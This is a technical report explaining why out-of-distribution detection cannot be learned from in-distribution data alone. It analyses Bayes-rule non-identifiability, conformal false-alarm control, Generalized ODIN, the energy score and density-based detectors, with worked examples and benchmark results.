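# Why out-of-distribution detection cannot be learned from in-distribution data alone

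## What in-distribution data determine and what they leave open

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a deployed machine-learning model comes from the same source as the model's training data. When an image classifier is trained on labelled photographs, the accuracy its developers measure holds for new photographs from the same source, but in use the classifier will also receive photographs from other sources. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, date the term to 2017 and give the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. It should reject the picture, but without a detector it will name a dish. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, written p_in, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from some other distribution encountered after training,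 written p_out.

Automated driving is the standard safety example. Yang and colleagues want a driving system to warn the driver and hand over control when it meets a scene unlike any in its training data. In the driverless architecture of *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), an anomaly monitor checks each scene for objects outside the training distribution. When it finds one, it raises a safety flag, the vehicle switches from learned perception to a deterministic fallback, and the system stores the sensor data for later retraining. If the monitor misses a strange scene, the vehicle relies on learned perception that nobody has tested on such scenes. A false alarm takes the learned perception out of service on a scene it could have handled.

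Inputs can depart from the training distribution in two main ways: semantic shift, which introduces classes absent from training, and covariate shift, which changes how inputs look but not their classes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates semantic shift with a driving system whose training classes don't include bicycles, and covariate shift with one that has to work at night. According to Yang and colleagues, detection research concentrates on semantic shift because a model with no label for an input should not make a prediction, whereas under covariate shift researchers more often want the model to still predict correctly. Which inputs a detector should reject therefore depends on what the user wants from the model.

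*Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) covers both kinds of shift with a single hidden domain variable, d, which is d_in if the input is ID and d_out if it is OOD. The probability that an input x is ID, p(d_in | x), is its domain posterior. Most detectors compute a score for each input rather than estimating this probability directly. Higher scores mean "more likely ID", and the detector rejects inputs that score below a threshold.

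At any given threshold a detector has two rates. The false-alarm rate is the share of ID inputs that it wrongly rejects, and the detection rate is the share of OOD inputs that it correctly rejects. Raising the threshold raises both. Two summary figures recur in the literature. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate, equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counted as half; 0.5 is chance. FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so a low value is good. (The phrase "false positive" is treacherous in this field. Yang and colleagues treat ID inputs as the positives, whereas Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, treat OOD inputs as the positives.)

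### The domain posterior by Bayes' rule

Let π, the outlier share, be the fraction of deployment inputs that are OOD. Deployment inputs then follow a mixture of the two distributions, and Bayes' rule gives

p(d_in | x) = (1 − π) p_in(x) / [(1 − π) p_in(x) + π p_out(x)].

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) uses the same formula and notes that it is defined only where the mixture has nonzero probability.

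A user of a classifier usually wants a class as well as a verdict on the domain. The quantity that covers both is the joint class-domain probability, the probability that x is ID and belongs to class y. It splits into two factors:

p(y, d_in | x) = p(y | d_in, x) · p(d_in | x).

Ordinary supervised learning estimates the first factor. Labelled ID data are draws from p_in(x, y), and with unlimited draws we could learn the ratio p_in(x, y) / p_in(x) on the support of p_in, the region where p_in puts its probability. The ratio is therefore identifiable there, meaning that the distribution of the observed data determines it. Off the support, the ratio is zero over zero, so the first factor is undefined. A trained network still returns class probabilities there, but they depend on how its architecture and training make it extrapolate.

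The second factor contains p_in, π and p_out, and ID data give information only about p_in. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that without OOD data, a learner has no information about the outlier share π, which could take any value in [0, 1). The learner also has no information about p_out.

Suppose an engineer tries to learn d by labeling every training input with its domain and training a classifier to predict the label. Every label is d_in, so the classifier reaches the lowest possible loss by answering d_in with probability 1 for any input. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe this trivial solution and report that it occurs in practice. For example, Deep SVDD, which scores an input by its distance from a central point in a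 learned space, maps every input, normal or not, to a single point if training runs for many passes over the data.

### Many posteriors fit the same training data

The derivation below shows that a better training objective would not fix the problem behind Deep SVDD's collapse. It uses only Bayes' rule and is original to this report, not a published theorem.

Let g be any function that assigns each input in the support of p_in a number above 0 and at most 1, and suppose 1/g has a finite mean M under p_in. Since g never exceeds 1, M is at least 1. Then some π and some p_out make g the correct domain posterior on the support.

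Setting g(x) equal to the posterior and solving for p_out gives

π p_out(x) = (1 − π) p_in(x) (1/g(x) − 1).

The right-hand side is never negative, so it can serve as a distribution once normalized. If p_out lies wholly within the support, summing over the support (or integrating, for continuous inputs) gives π on the left and (1 − π)(M − 1) on the right. These are equal when π = 1 − 1/M. So if p_out is proportional to p_in(1/g − 1) and the outlier share is 1 − 1/M, the domain posterior is exactly g. In the limiting case where g equals 1 everywhere, M is 1 and π is 0, so the deployment has no OOD inputs.

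Changing g in this construction does not change p_in, so a training set of any size has the same probability under every choice of g and provides no evidence for one over another. Class labels do not help either, because the joint distribution p_in(x, y) is also the same for every g.

Knowing the outlier share π, say from an audit, narrows the possibilities somewhat. Then p_out may put some of its probability outside the support of p_in, where the posterior is 0. The probability it puts inside the support is (1 − π)(M − 1)/π, which cannot exceed 1, so M is at most 1/(1 − π). (If the support fills the whole input space, M must equal this bound.) At π = 0.5 the bound is 2, and Markov's inequality then implies that at most 20% of ID inputs can have a posterior of 0.1 or less. This limits how many ID inputs can have a low posterior but does not determine which ones do, and a detector needs that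 information.

An example with three possible inputs, a, b and c, shows how much in-distribution data leave undetermined. Suppose the developer knows that π is 0.5. Two worlds have the same p_in but different p_out.

| Input | p_in | p_out, world A | Domain posterior, world A | p_out, world B | Domain posterior, world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.357 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
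| c | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

The posterior of c in world A, for instance, is 0.5 × 0.1 divided by (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9), or 0.1. M is 2 in both worlds, as it must be. The training data are identical, but the ranking reverses, so a is the safest input to accept in world A and the least safe in world B. A detector that ranks inputs by p_in has an AUROC of 0.925 in world A and a worse-than-chance 0.295 in world B. The joint class-domain probability also differs between the worlds. If class 1 has probability 0.9 at input a given that a is ID, the probability that a is ID and belongs to class 1 is 0.9 in world A and 0.321 in world B. A system that acts only when this probability exceeds 0.5 would act on a in world A but not in world B.

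Strange inputs are often rare under p_in, but world B can also arise in practice. A camera that freezes and repeatedly sends the same ordinary street scene produces a p_out much like the one in world B, concentrated on something common in training. A developer who judges that deployment will resemble world A may be right about a particular product, but that judgement relies on knowledge about p_out that the training set did not supply.

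Knowing p_in would be enough in one situation, when p_in and p_out never overlap. Every input inside the support of p_in is then ID and every input outside it is OOD, so anyone who knew the support exactly could detect OOD inputs without error. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, consider this plausible for common image benchmarks, since nobody would expect to draw a house number from a distribution of animals and vehicles, however many samples they drew. But "no overlap" is already an assumption about p_out, and a finite sample doesn't reveal the support of p_in. Training images are scattered points in a space of thousands of dimensions, so a further rule is needed to determine which of the gaps between them count as inside the support. Fang and colleagues' impossibility theorems also extend to cases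 without overlap.

### False alarms can be controlled

ID data do determine the error rate on ID inputs. For a fixed score and threshold, this false-alarm rate is the probability under p_in that the score falls below the threshold. It does not depend on π or p_out, so it can be estimated from a held-out sample of ID inputs. In the example, the rule "reject c" has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 in both worlds.

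Conformal inference, a family of methods that attach finite-sample guarantees to the output of an arbitrary model, turns this estimate into a guarantee. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, split the ID data into two parts. They train the score s on the first part and then compute the scores of the n inputs in the second, the calibration set. A new input x receives the conformal p-value

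p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at or below s(x)) / (n + 1).

A small p(x) means that few calibration inputs looked as odd as x. If x is ID, the probability that p(x) ≤ t is at most t, for every t between 0 and 1. A detector that rejects x whenever p(x) ≤ t therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most t.

The reason is that when x is ID, its score and the calibration scores are n + 1 draws from one distribution, so in the absence of ties the new score is equally likely to take any rank from lowest to highest. With n = 99, the p-value is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. A threshold of 0.05 rejects x when at most four calibration scores are at or below its own, which has a 5% probability if x is ID. This guarantee holds even if the score is random noise. But with fewer than 19 calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is above 0.05, so the detector never rejects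 anything.

The ranking argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration inputs and the new input is equally probable. Independent draws from p_in meet this condition. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design that builds on the same p-value, also states that the score must be trained independently of the calibration data. Exchangeability can fail in practice. If all the calibration images were taken in summer, winter images are not exchangeable with them, and the alarm rate on winter images can be far above t, even if the developer wanted them to count as ID.

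Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies only to the false-alarm rate averaged over possible calibration sets. A company has one calibration set, and if that set is unlucky, the false-alarm rate stays above t as long as the company uses it. Bates and colleagues therefore construct a second, more cautious p-value. The user picks δ in advance, and with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the false-alarm rate is at most t for all values of t at once. This stronger guarantee sometimes reduces the number of detections.

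They also apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses together, to the conformal p-values of a batch of test inputs, and prove that it controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of ID inputs among those rejected. That share depends on p_out. If a detector rejects c, 90% of the inputs it rejects are OOD in world A and none are OOD in world B. This result is consistent with the non-identifiability argument because the procedure uses the whole test batch as well as ID data. It rejects more inputs when small p-values are more numerous, so unlabelled deployment data supply information that the training set lacks. The guarantee does not ensure that the procedure detects any OOD inputs, because a procedure that rejects no inputs makes no false discoveries.

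ID data do not determine the detection rate. "Reject c" catches 90% of OOD inputs in world A and none in world B, with a 10% false-alarm rate in both. This limits which safety requirements developers can verify with ID data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) advise developers to specify a false positive rate at a stated true positive rate instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". The advice is sound, but ID data can verify only the false-alarm rate. The detection rate has no definite value until someone specifies the OOD inputs. For example, a traffic-sign detector for the European market might face Chinese signs (Hodge and colleagues' example) or fog, and its detection rates for the two can be largely unrelated.

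### The best score is a ratio

For a developer who knew p_out, the choice of score would be settled. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result of 1933 on hypothesis tests, implies that the best score is the likelihood ratio

r(x) = p_in(x) / p_out(x).

Rejecting the inputs with the lowest ratios p_in(x)/p_out(x) gives the highest possible detection rate at every false-alarm rate. Rejecting x adds p_in(x) to the false-alarm rate and p_out(x) to the detection rate, so the best inputs to reject are those where p_out is large relative to p_in. In world A, rejecting c adds 0.1 to the false-alarm rate and 0.9 to the detection rate. In world B, rejecting c still adds 0.1 to the false-alarm rate but adds nothing to the detection rate. The best input to reject there is a, which adds 0.5 to the false-alarm rate and 0.9 to the detection rate. Even the best ranking in world B has an AUROC of only 0.705, because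 the two distributions overlap heavily on a, and perfect knowledge of p_out would not remove that overlap.

The likelihood ratio ranks inputs in the same order as the domain posterior. Dividing the top and bottom of Bayes' formula by (1 − π) p_in(x) gives

p(d_in | x) = 1 / [1 + (π / (1 − π)) / r(x)],

which rises with r(x) whatever the outlier share, as long as π lies strictly between 0 and 1. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, use an equivalent formula as a second, Bayesian argument for the ratio. The outlier share does change the posterior's values, sometimes drastically. At π = 0.5 input c in world A has a posterior of 0.1, and at π = 0.01 the figure is about 0.92, yet c remains the most suspect of the three inputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that two scores have the same AUROC for every pair of distributions exactly when one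 is a strictly increasing function of the other, and that such scores also share the same FPR@95. An error about π therefore spoils the reading of a score as a probability, and may put the threshold in the wrong place, but it leaves the ranking intact. An error about p_out can reverse the ranking.

Paplhám and colleagues observe that the ratio does not depend at all on the loss on the prediction task, so OOD detection does not measure the classifier's error. A classifier may label an OOD night-time photograph correctly and an ID photograph incorrectly. The researchers compared fourteen methods of estimating uncertainty on images with repeated human labels. The ranking by OOD detection was largely different from the ranking by how well each method located the classifier's avoidable error.

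With ID data alone, a developer can in principle estimate the numerator of r(x). Zhang and Wischik note that the denominator, p_out, is hard to obtain. They interpret many existing detectors as likelihood ratios with a stand-in for p_out, which may be a collection of other images or may be implicit in the score's formula. Hsu and colleagues wrote that without supervision on d there is "no principled way" to learn the joint probability or the domain posterior, and they looked for a substitute in the classifier's structure.

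## A classifier built to separate class from domain: Generalized ODIN

Generalized ODIN builds on two earlier detectors that work with an ordinary classifier. The last layer of such a classifier gives each class i a real number f_i(x), called its logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into class probabilities:

p(y = i | x) = exp(f_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)).

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability, as a detection score because they had found that a classifier tends to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the score reached an AUROC of 95 against photographs of scenes. (Papers in this field usually give AUROC as a percentage, so chance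 is 50.) The score did much worse on outliers close to the training data. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, the AUROC was 80 against tweets but only 61 against weblogs, whose style is closer to newswire.

The score can rank inputs well even when its values are misleading. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the top class probability averaged 91%. The AUROC was still 90, because real digits usually scored even higher.

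Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, kept the trained classifier and changed the score in two ways. Their detector, ODIN, first divides every logit by a temperature T of up to 1,000 before applying the softmax. At such temperatures the class probabilities are nearly equal, and their small differences depend almost entirely on the average gap between the largest logit and the others. In their experiments, this gap tended to be wider for ID images than for OOD images.

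ODIN also shifts each pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score S:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ log S(x)).

It then scores x̃ instead of x. To a first approximation, the shift raises log S by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. The gradient tended to be larger at ID images, so their scores rose more and the gap between ID and OOD scores widened.

Both steps rely on regularities that Liang and colleagues observed in particular OOD images, and they also used OOD images to set T and ε. For each OOD dataset, they held out 1,000 images, tried ten temperatures and 21 values of ε, and kept the pair with the lowest FPR@95. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and cropped images from TinyImageNet, a set of 200 object classes, as OOD data, FPR@95 fell from 34.7% to 4.3%. The gain was much smaller when the outliers came from the same source as the training data. When they trained a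 network on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and used the other 20 as OOD data, FPR@95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

### The quotient and the architecture

Hsu and colleagues wanted ODIN's performance without its OOD tuning data. They began with the overconfidence of classifiers, citing the 91% figure for noise. They rearranged the two factors of the joint class-domain probability, so that what an ordinary classifier estimates becomes a quotient:

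p(y | d_in, x) = p(y, d_in | x) / p(d_in | x).

If an OOD input's best class has a joint class-domain probability of 0.09 and its domain posterior is 0.1, the quotient is 0.9, so the classifier reports 90% confidence even though both probabilities are low. The 0.9 is the correct probability of that class if the input is ID, but a system that has to decide whether to act needs the joint probability or the domain posterior. This explanation cannot account for the 91%, however, because random noise given to a digit classifier almost certainly lies outside the support of p_in, where the quotient is undefined.

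Without domain labels, Hsu and colleagues wrote, "we need to insert assumptions or prior knowledge about the task". The prior knowledge they inserted was the form of the quotient. They gave the network two branches and defined each logit as a ratio:

f_i(x) = h_i(x) / g(x).

Both branches take as input z, the features from the layer before the output. The denominator g applies a linear function to z, then batch normalization (a rescaling that speeds up training) and finally a sigmoid, which puts the result between 0 and 1. For the numerator they tried three functions, each with a learned vector w_i for every class:

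- the inner product of w_i and z, plus a constant, as in an ordinary classifier;
- minus the squared Euclidean distance between w_i and z;
- the cosine of the angle between w_i and z.

Training uses only class labels. The softmax turns the ratios into class probabilities, and the network minimizes cross-entropy, which is minus the log of the probability it gives to the correct class. At test time, the detector uses either the largest h_i(x) or g(x) as its score. Fixing g at 1 in the inner-product version produces an ordinary classifier.

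The method keeps ODIN's pixel shift but chooses ε differently. Hsu and colleagues tried six values and chose the one that gave held-out ID images the highest total score after the shift. They argued that a shift that raises ID scores a lot should separate them from OOD scores. This is an assumption about p_out, because an ε that raised OOD scores just as much would meet the criterion equally well.

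### Why h and g need not be the two probabilities

Hsu and colleagues argue that training pushes h toward the joint probability and g toward the domain posterior. The network can lower its loss by raising h or by lowering g. Where training data are dense, they say, h reaches high values easily, so training does little to lower g. Where the data are sparse, h tends to stay small, so the network lowers g instead. Both h and g would then be high in dense regions and low in sparse ones.

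The derivative of the loss shows when this pressure exists. For an input with correct class y, the derivative with respect to g is (h_y − h̄)/g², where h̄ is the average of the h_i weighted by the class probabilities. Lowering g therefore reduces the loss when h_y is above that average. When the network confidently misclassifies a training image, h_y is below the average, and raising g reduces the loss. Mislabelled and atypical images are often confidently misclassified, so in some sparse regions the pressure is the reverse of what the argument requires. The loss is also computed only on training images, so the values of g on OOD inputs depend on whatever function the network learned for ID ones.

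A more basic difficulty is that the loss depends on h and g only through their ratio, so multiplying both by any positive function a(x) leaves every logit unchanged. Suppose two inputs, u and v, both have logits (3, 1), which give the first class a probability of 0.88. One network could produce these logits with h = (0.9, 0.3) and g = 0.3 at u, and h = (0.3, 0.1) and g = 0.1 at v. Another could swap these values between u and v. The two networks have the same loss and the same class probabilities, but they rank u and v in opposite orders, whether the score is max h or g. The order can change only because a(x) varies with x; a constant factor would preserve it.

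If h and g were real probabilities, h summed over classes would also have to equal g, because the joint probability summed over classes is the domain posterior. In the example, h sums to 1.2 where g is 0.3, and to 0.4 where g is 0.1. Nothing in the architecture enforces this equality, and training works against it. If h and g were exactly the two probabilities, each logit h_i/g would be a class probability between 0 and 1. The softmax of such logits can't give any class more than e/(e + C − 1), where C is the number of classes. That is 23% for ten classes and under 3% for a hundred. A network that minimizes cross-entropy on images it can classify will move well away from such a solution.

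The trouble arises because the architecture puts the quotient in the logits, whereas the probability formula applies to the softmax's output. Setting f_i = log h_i − log g would correct this, but adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax's output, so log g would cancel and the loss would not depend on g.

Hsu and colleagues say only that h and g are encouraged to "behave similarly" to the probabilities, and that the structure "does not necessarily guarantee" the decomposition. A detector needs only the right ranking, so similar behaviour could be enough. The limits built into the network determine which ranking it produces. The sigmoid keeps g below 1, a cosine cannot exceed 1, and both branches must be simple functions of the same features. These limits may suit a given application, but they do not come from the training data. In worlds A and B of the three-input example,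 the same training run produces the same g, which cannot rank both a above c and c above a.

The choice of h makes a large difference in practice. Hsu and colleagues trained a network called ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 with each of the three versions and measured the AUROC of both branches without the pixel shift. Three of their eight OOD sets show the range:

| Version and score | House numbers (SVHN) | Scenes (LSUN, resized) | Gaussian noise |
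|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, maximum softmax probability | 75.1 | 76.2 | 51.5 |
| Inner product, max h | 89.6 | 78.4 | 31.9 |
| Inner product, g | 87.9 | 46.0 | 27.0 |
| Distance, max h | 91.5 | 95.5 | 99.9 |
| Distance, g | 75.3 | 43.0 | 7.8 |
| Cosine, max h | 93.6 | 92.0 | 99.3 |
| Cosine, g | 54.3 | 44.6 | 99.4 |

The branch meant to act as the domain posterior, g, scores below chance on scenes in every version. On noise, it is nearly perfect in the cosine version and almost perfectly wrong in the distance version, although both networks had the same training images and loss function. Its scores on scenes also have standard deviations of 10 to 14 points over three training runs.

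On CIFAR-10, g did better, with an average AUROC of at least 85 on each of the eight OOD sets in all three versions. Hsu and colleagues suspect that overfitting caused the failures on CIFAR-100. When they added dropout, which randomly disables features during training, g's AUROC on the scenes rose to between 74 and 78. But dropout also lowered the cosine version's AUROC for g on noise from 99.4 to 34.9. Dropout changes which solution the network finds, and it can improve detection of one kind of outlier while worsening detection of another.

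The largest h is much more reliable than g in the distance and cosine versions, probably because an input can have a high h only if its features lie near the learned vector of some class or point in nearly the same direction. Using h to detect OOD inputs therefore relies on a geometric assumption that their features won't be this close to any class vector. This assumption doesn't depend on h being a probability.

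### Results on small images

In their main comparison, published in 2020, Hsu and colleagues used the cosine version, with max h as the score and the pixel shift chosen on ID images. They trained a DenseNet, a standard image network of the time, on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and tested it on eight OOD sets. They compared their method with others, including ODIN with T fixed at 1,000 and ε chosen on ID data alone, and a detector by Lee and colleagues that measures the Mahalanobis distance from an input's features to the nearest class average. None of the methods used OOD data for training or tuning.

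With CIFAR-100 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data, Generalized ODIN had an AUROC of 95.9, compared with 78.1 for the baseline, maximum softmax probability, 85.6 for ODIN and 89.9 for the Mahalanobis detector. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it detected 77.0% of the SVHN images, and the baseline detected 18.9%. Generalized ODIN beat the baseline in all sixteen pairings of ID and OOD data, but classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell slightly, from 77.0% to 75.9%. Hsu and colleagues think the drop may be a natural consequence of giving the network an extra term, g, to fit the loss with.

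They also compared their results with published figures for ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector, both tuned on each OOD set. With DenseNet, Generalized ODIN had the highest AUROC in five of six comparisons without seeing any outliers. The exception was CIFAR-100 against SVHN, where the tuned Mahalanobis detector reached 97.2. With ResNet-34, the tuned Mahalanobis detector was slightly ahead. However, the tuned figures came from another paper's training runs.

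The older detectors usually lost accuracy without OOD data. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, ODIN's AUROC was 95.5 with tuning and 89.6 without. With ResNet-34, the untuned version scored 63.9 on that pair, far below the 87.7 of the plain maximum softmax probability, which ODIN was meant to improve on. So choosing ε from ID data alone is not safe with every score, even though it worked well with the cosine.

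### New classes and new styles

These benchmarks pair photographs of objects with house numbers, scenes or noise, so the OOD images usually differ from the training images in style as well as content. To separate the two kinds of difference, Hsu and colleagues turned to DomainNet, a dataset of larger images that shows the same 345 classes in several styles. They trained ResNet-34 on photographs of the first 173 classes, a subset they call real-A. Photographs of the remaining classes, real-B, are then a pure semantic shift. Drawings of the first 173 classes are a pure covariate shift, and drawings of the remaining classes combine the two. The AUROCs below are averages over three runs, again without OOD data:

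| OOD set | Difference from training | Maximum softmax probability | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| real-B | new classes | 75.1 | 69.9 | 53.6 | 69.8 |
| sketch-A | new style | 75.5 | 80.7 | 59.5 | 84.5 |
| sketch-B | both | 81.8 | 85.7 | 60.4 | 89.1 |
| quickdraw-A | new style | 78.8 | 96.4 | 67.4 | 96.9 |
| quickdraw-B | both | 80.5 | 96.9 | 66.1 | 97.4 |
| Gaussian noise | both | 71.3 | 95.5 | 99.9 | 99.4 |

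Generalized ODIN beats the baseline by 18 points on quickdraw-A, a set of crude line drawings of familiar classes, but falls 5 points below it on photographs of unfamiliar classes. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it detects only 14.0% of those photographs, compared with 15.3% for the baseline. Its AUROC on drawings is nearly the same whether the classes are known (96.9) or new (97.4).

The built-in assumption therefore fits outliers that look unlike the training images. A photograph of an unfamiliar animal contains fur, eyes and grass, and a network trained on other photographs will probably give it features close to those of one of its training classes. This makes the detector a poor fit for a product that must stop when it meets an unknown object, because it would accept most photographs of new classes and reject most drawings of known ones, some of which the classifier might have labelled correctly.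 For a product that should work only on photographs, rejecting the drawings would be right. The researchers tested only one division of the classes in one dataset, DomainNet, but the reversal is large enough to show that average performance on house numbers, scenes and noise is a poor guide to performance on new classes.

Later comparisons found a similar weakness in ODIN. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares 35 methods on near-OOD sets, which differ from the ID data only in their classes, and far-OOD sets, which also differ obviously in style. On an enlarged version of this test bed, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that ODIN scores below the maximum softmax probability on near-OOD images in all four benchmarks, though no method does best on every dataset. The original *OpenOOD* counts Generalized ODIN among the methods that change how the classifier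 is trained, and found that methods which leave a trained classifier alone are generally no worse than those that require training. A developer who retrains a network to give it h and g branches therefore can't count on getting a better detector.

Zhang and colleagues also list the 2020 paper among works that set their parameters on test samples, which is only partly fair. Hsu and colleagues chose ε without any OOD images, but they computed their benchmark scores on the same ID images they had used to choose it.

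### The energy score

A popular alternative drops the second branch and takes its score from the logits of an ordinary classifier. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of an input as

E(x) = −log Σ_i exp(f_i(x)),

and use −E(x) as the score, so that large logits suggest an ID input. Their example is a pair of images, one from CIFAR-10 and one from SVHN, whose maximum softmax probabilities are 1.0 and 0.99. The negative energies are 11.19 and 7.11, which are much easier to tell apart. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, the score cut the average FPR@95 over six OOD sets from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose by only one point, from 90.9 to 91.9, and on SVHN it fell slightly.

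Liu and colleagues say that the energy is "theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs". For a classifier trained with cross-entropy alone, this claim is open to the same objection as h and g. Adding any function c(x) to every logit raises the score −E(x) by c(x) but leaves the class probabilities unchanged, because the softmax multiplies its numerator and denominator by exp(c(x)). For example, logits of (3, 1) give a score of 3.13 and logits of (−2, −4) give −1.87, but both pairs give the first class a probability of 0.88. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) describes c(x) as an extra degree of freedom in the softmax, and *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (2025) proves that such a shift can move the score without limit in either direction.

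Liu and colleagues support their claim with the gradient of the loss, which lowers the energy of the correct class and raises the energies of the others. But these changes sum to zero, since the decrease is proportional to 1 − p(y | x) and the increases are proportional to the probabilities of the other classes, which add up to the same amount. Changing c(x) alone therefore doesn't change the loss. The score can still be useful, because c(x) also depends on where training starts and the path it follows. If each step changed an input's logits directly, their sum would stay the same, so the starting values would determine c(x). The network would then become more confident by spreading its logits apart, which raises −E(x). In a real network all inputs share the same weights, so c(x) also depends on the architecture.

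The maximum softmax probability does not have this freedom, because it depends only on differences between logits, where c(x) cancels. ID data therefore determine its ideal value wherever p_in is positive. That value is the largest p(y | d_in, x), which leaves out the domain posterior. The scores h, g and −E(x) could in principle carry information about the domain, but cross-entropy does not determine their values.

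*TriScore* (2026) adjusts the energy score without removing the freedom. Some classes have systematically larger logits than others, whatever the input, so *TriScore* subtracts each class's average logit on ID data before computing the energy. This corrects offsets that are constant across inputs, but it does not remove a shift c(x) that varies from one input to the next.

Training with outlier data does remove it. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned their network to give low energy to ID images and high energy to a large collection of other images, and average FPR@95 on CIFAR-10 fell to 3.3%. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the ideal solution to this training problem makes −E(x) a linear function of the domain posterior, with the collected images as p_out. The score is then equivalent to that of a classifier trained to distinguish ID images from the collected ones.

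Training on ID data alone can also determine c(x). *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) treats Σ_i exp(f_i(x)) as an unnormalized probability density over inputs, so shifting the logits of one input changes the density the model assigns to it. Training then has to fit the density of the training inputs as well as their labels, which Liu and colleagues describe as potentially intractable and unstable. If the fit succeeds, −E(x) equals log p_in(x) plus a constant, and how well the detector works depends on how reliably low density under p_in indicates that an input is OOD.

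## Density models: treating improbable inputs as outliers

The simplest density-based detector uses only p_in, the numerator of the likelihood ratio, which can be learned from in-distribution data. A developer fits a density model to the training inputs, ignoring their labels, and the detector rejects every input whose estimated density is below a threshold. (A density is probability per unit of volume, so integrating it over a region gives the probability of that region.) Christopher Bishop proposed such a detector for neural networks in 1994. According to Zhang and Wischik, he already saw it as a choice between two distributions, with p_out set to a constant. If p_out(x) equals a constant c, the best score is p_in(x)/c, which ranks inputs the same way as p_in(x). A density threshold is therefore optimal when outliers are spread evenly over the input space.

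It is strange to expect image outliers to be uniformly distributed over pixel values, because nearly every draw from a uniform distribution looks like television static. A density threshold on pixels is therefore the best possible detector of static, but nothing guarantees that it also works on other outliers.

### The coordinates decide the ranking

Whether probability is spread evenly depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose a factory inspects round pellets whose radius x, in millimetres, lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2x, so large pellets are more common than small ones. One inspector records the radius, another the cross-sectional area and a third the volume, which are x, x² and x³ up to constant factors. These records contain the same information, but their densities differ. If u is an increasing function of x, the density of u is the density of x divided by the derivative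 du/dx, because stretching an interval spreads the same probability over a greater length.

| Recorded quantity | Its density | Density at x = 0.2 | Density at x = 0.9 | Pellets rejected at a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius, x | 2x | 0.4 | 1.8 | radius below 0.224 |
| Area, x² | 1 | 1 | 1 | no threshold achieves 5% |
| Volume, x³ | 2/(3x) | 3.33 | 0.74 | radius above 0.975 |

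All three inspectors know p_in perfectly, but the one who records radius rejects the smallest pellets, the one who records volume rejects the largest, and the one who records area must either accept all pellets or reject all of them. Each detector is optimal if outliers are uniformly distributed over the quantity its inspector records, and the ID data provide no reason to prefer one of these assumptions over the others.

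Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that the problem is general. For any continuous score that stays above some positive number, and any p_in that is positive throughout a convex space, there is an invertible recoding of the inputs in which the density at every point equals that score. The recoding only has to change one coordinate, stretching it where the score should be low and compressing it where the score should be high. Even if the overall distribution must stay the same, such as a Gaussian, a recoding in two or more dimensions can make a chosen inlier and a chosen outlier exchange densities. Training a network to turn images into Gaussian noise and then thresholding the density of the noise therefore does not avoid the problem.

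Le Lan and Dinh trace the problem to the definition of a density as probability per unit volume, where a reference measure assigns a volume to each region. Changing coordinates changes these volumes, and therefore the density. The likelihood ratio p_in/p_out avoids the problem because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels.

Le Lan and Dinh admit that few people choose coordinates to fool a detector, but they add that cameras and image-processing software also transform what they record, and nobody chose those transformations with outlier detection in mind. They also give an example in ordinary colour values, an image in which almost all the pixels are shades of black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. A viewer notices the white specks. But the black pixels occupy a thousand times the colour volume of the white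 ones, so both have a density of about 0.001, and a density threshold picks out only the grey, at 0.0001. One could defend that result because the grey pixels are the rarest, but whether they or the white specks are the outliers depends on what the user wants to find.

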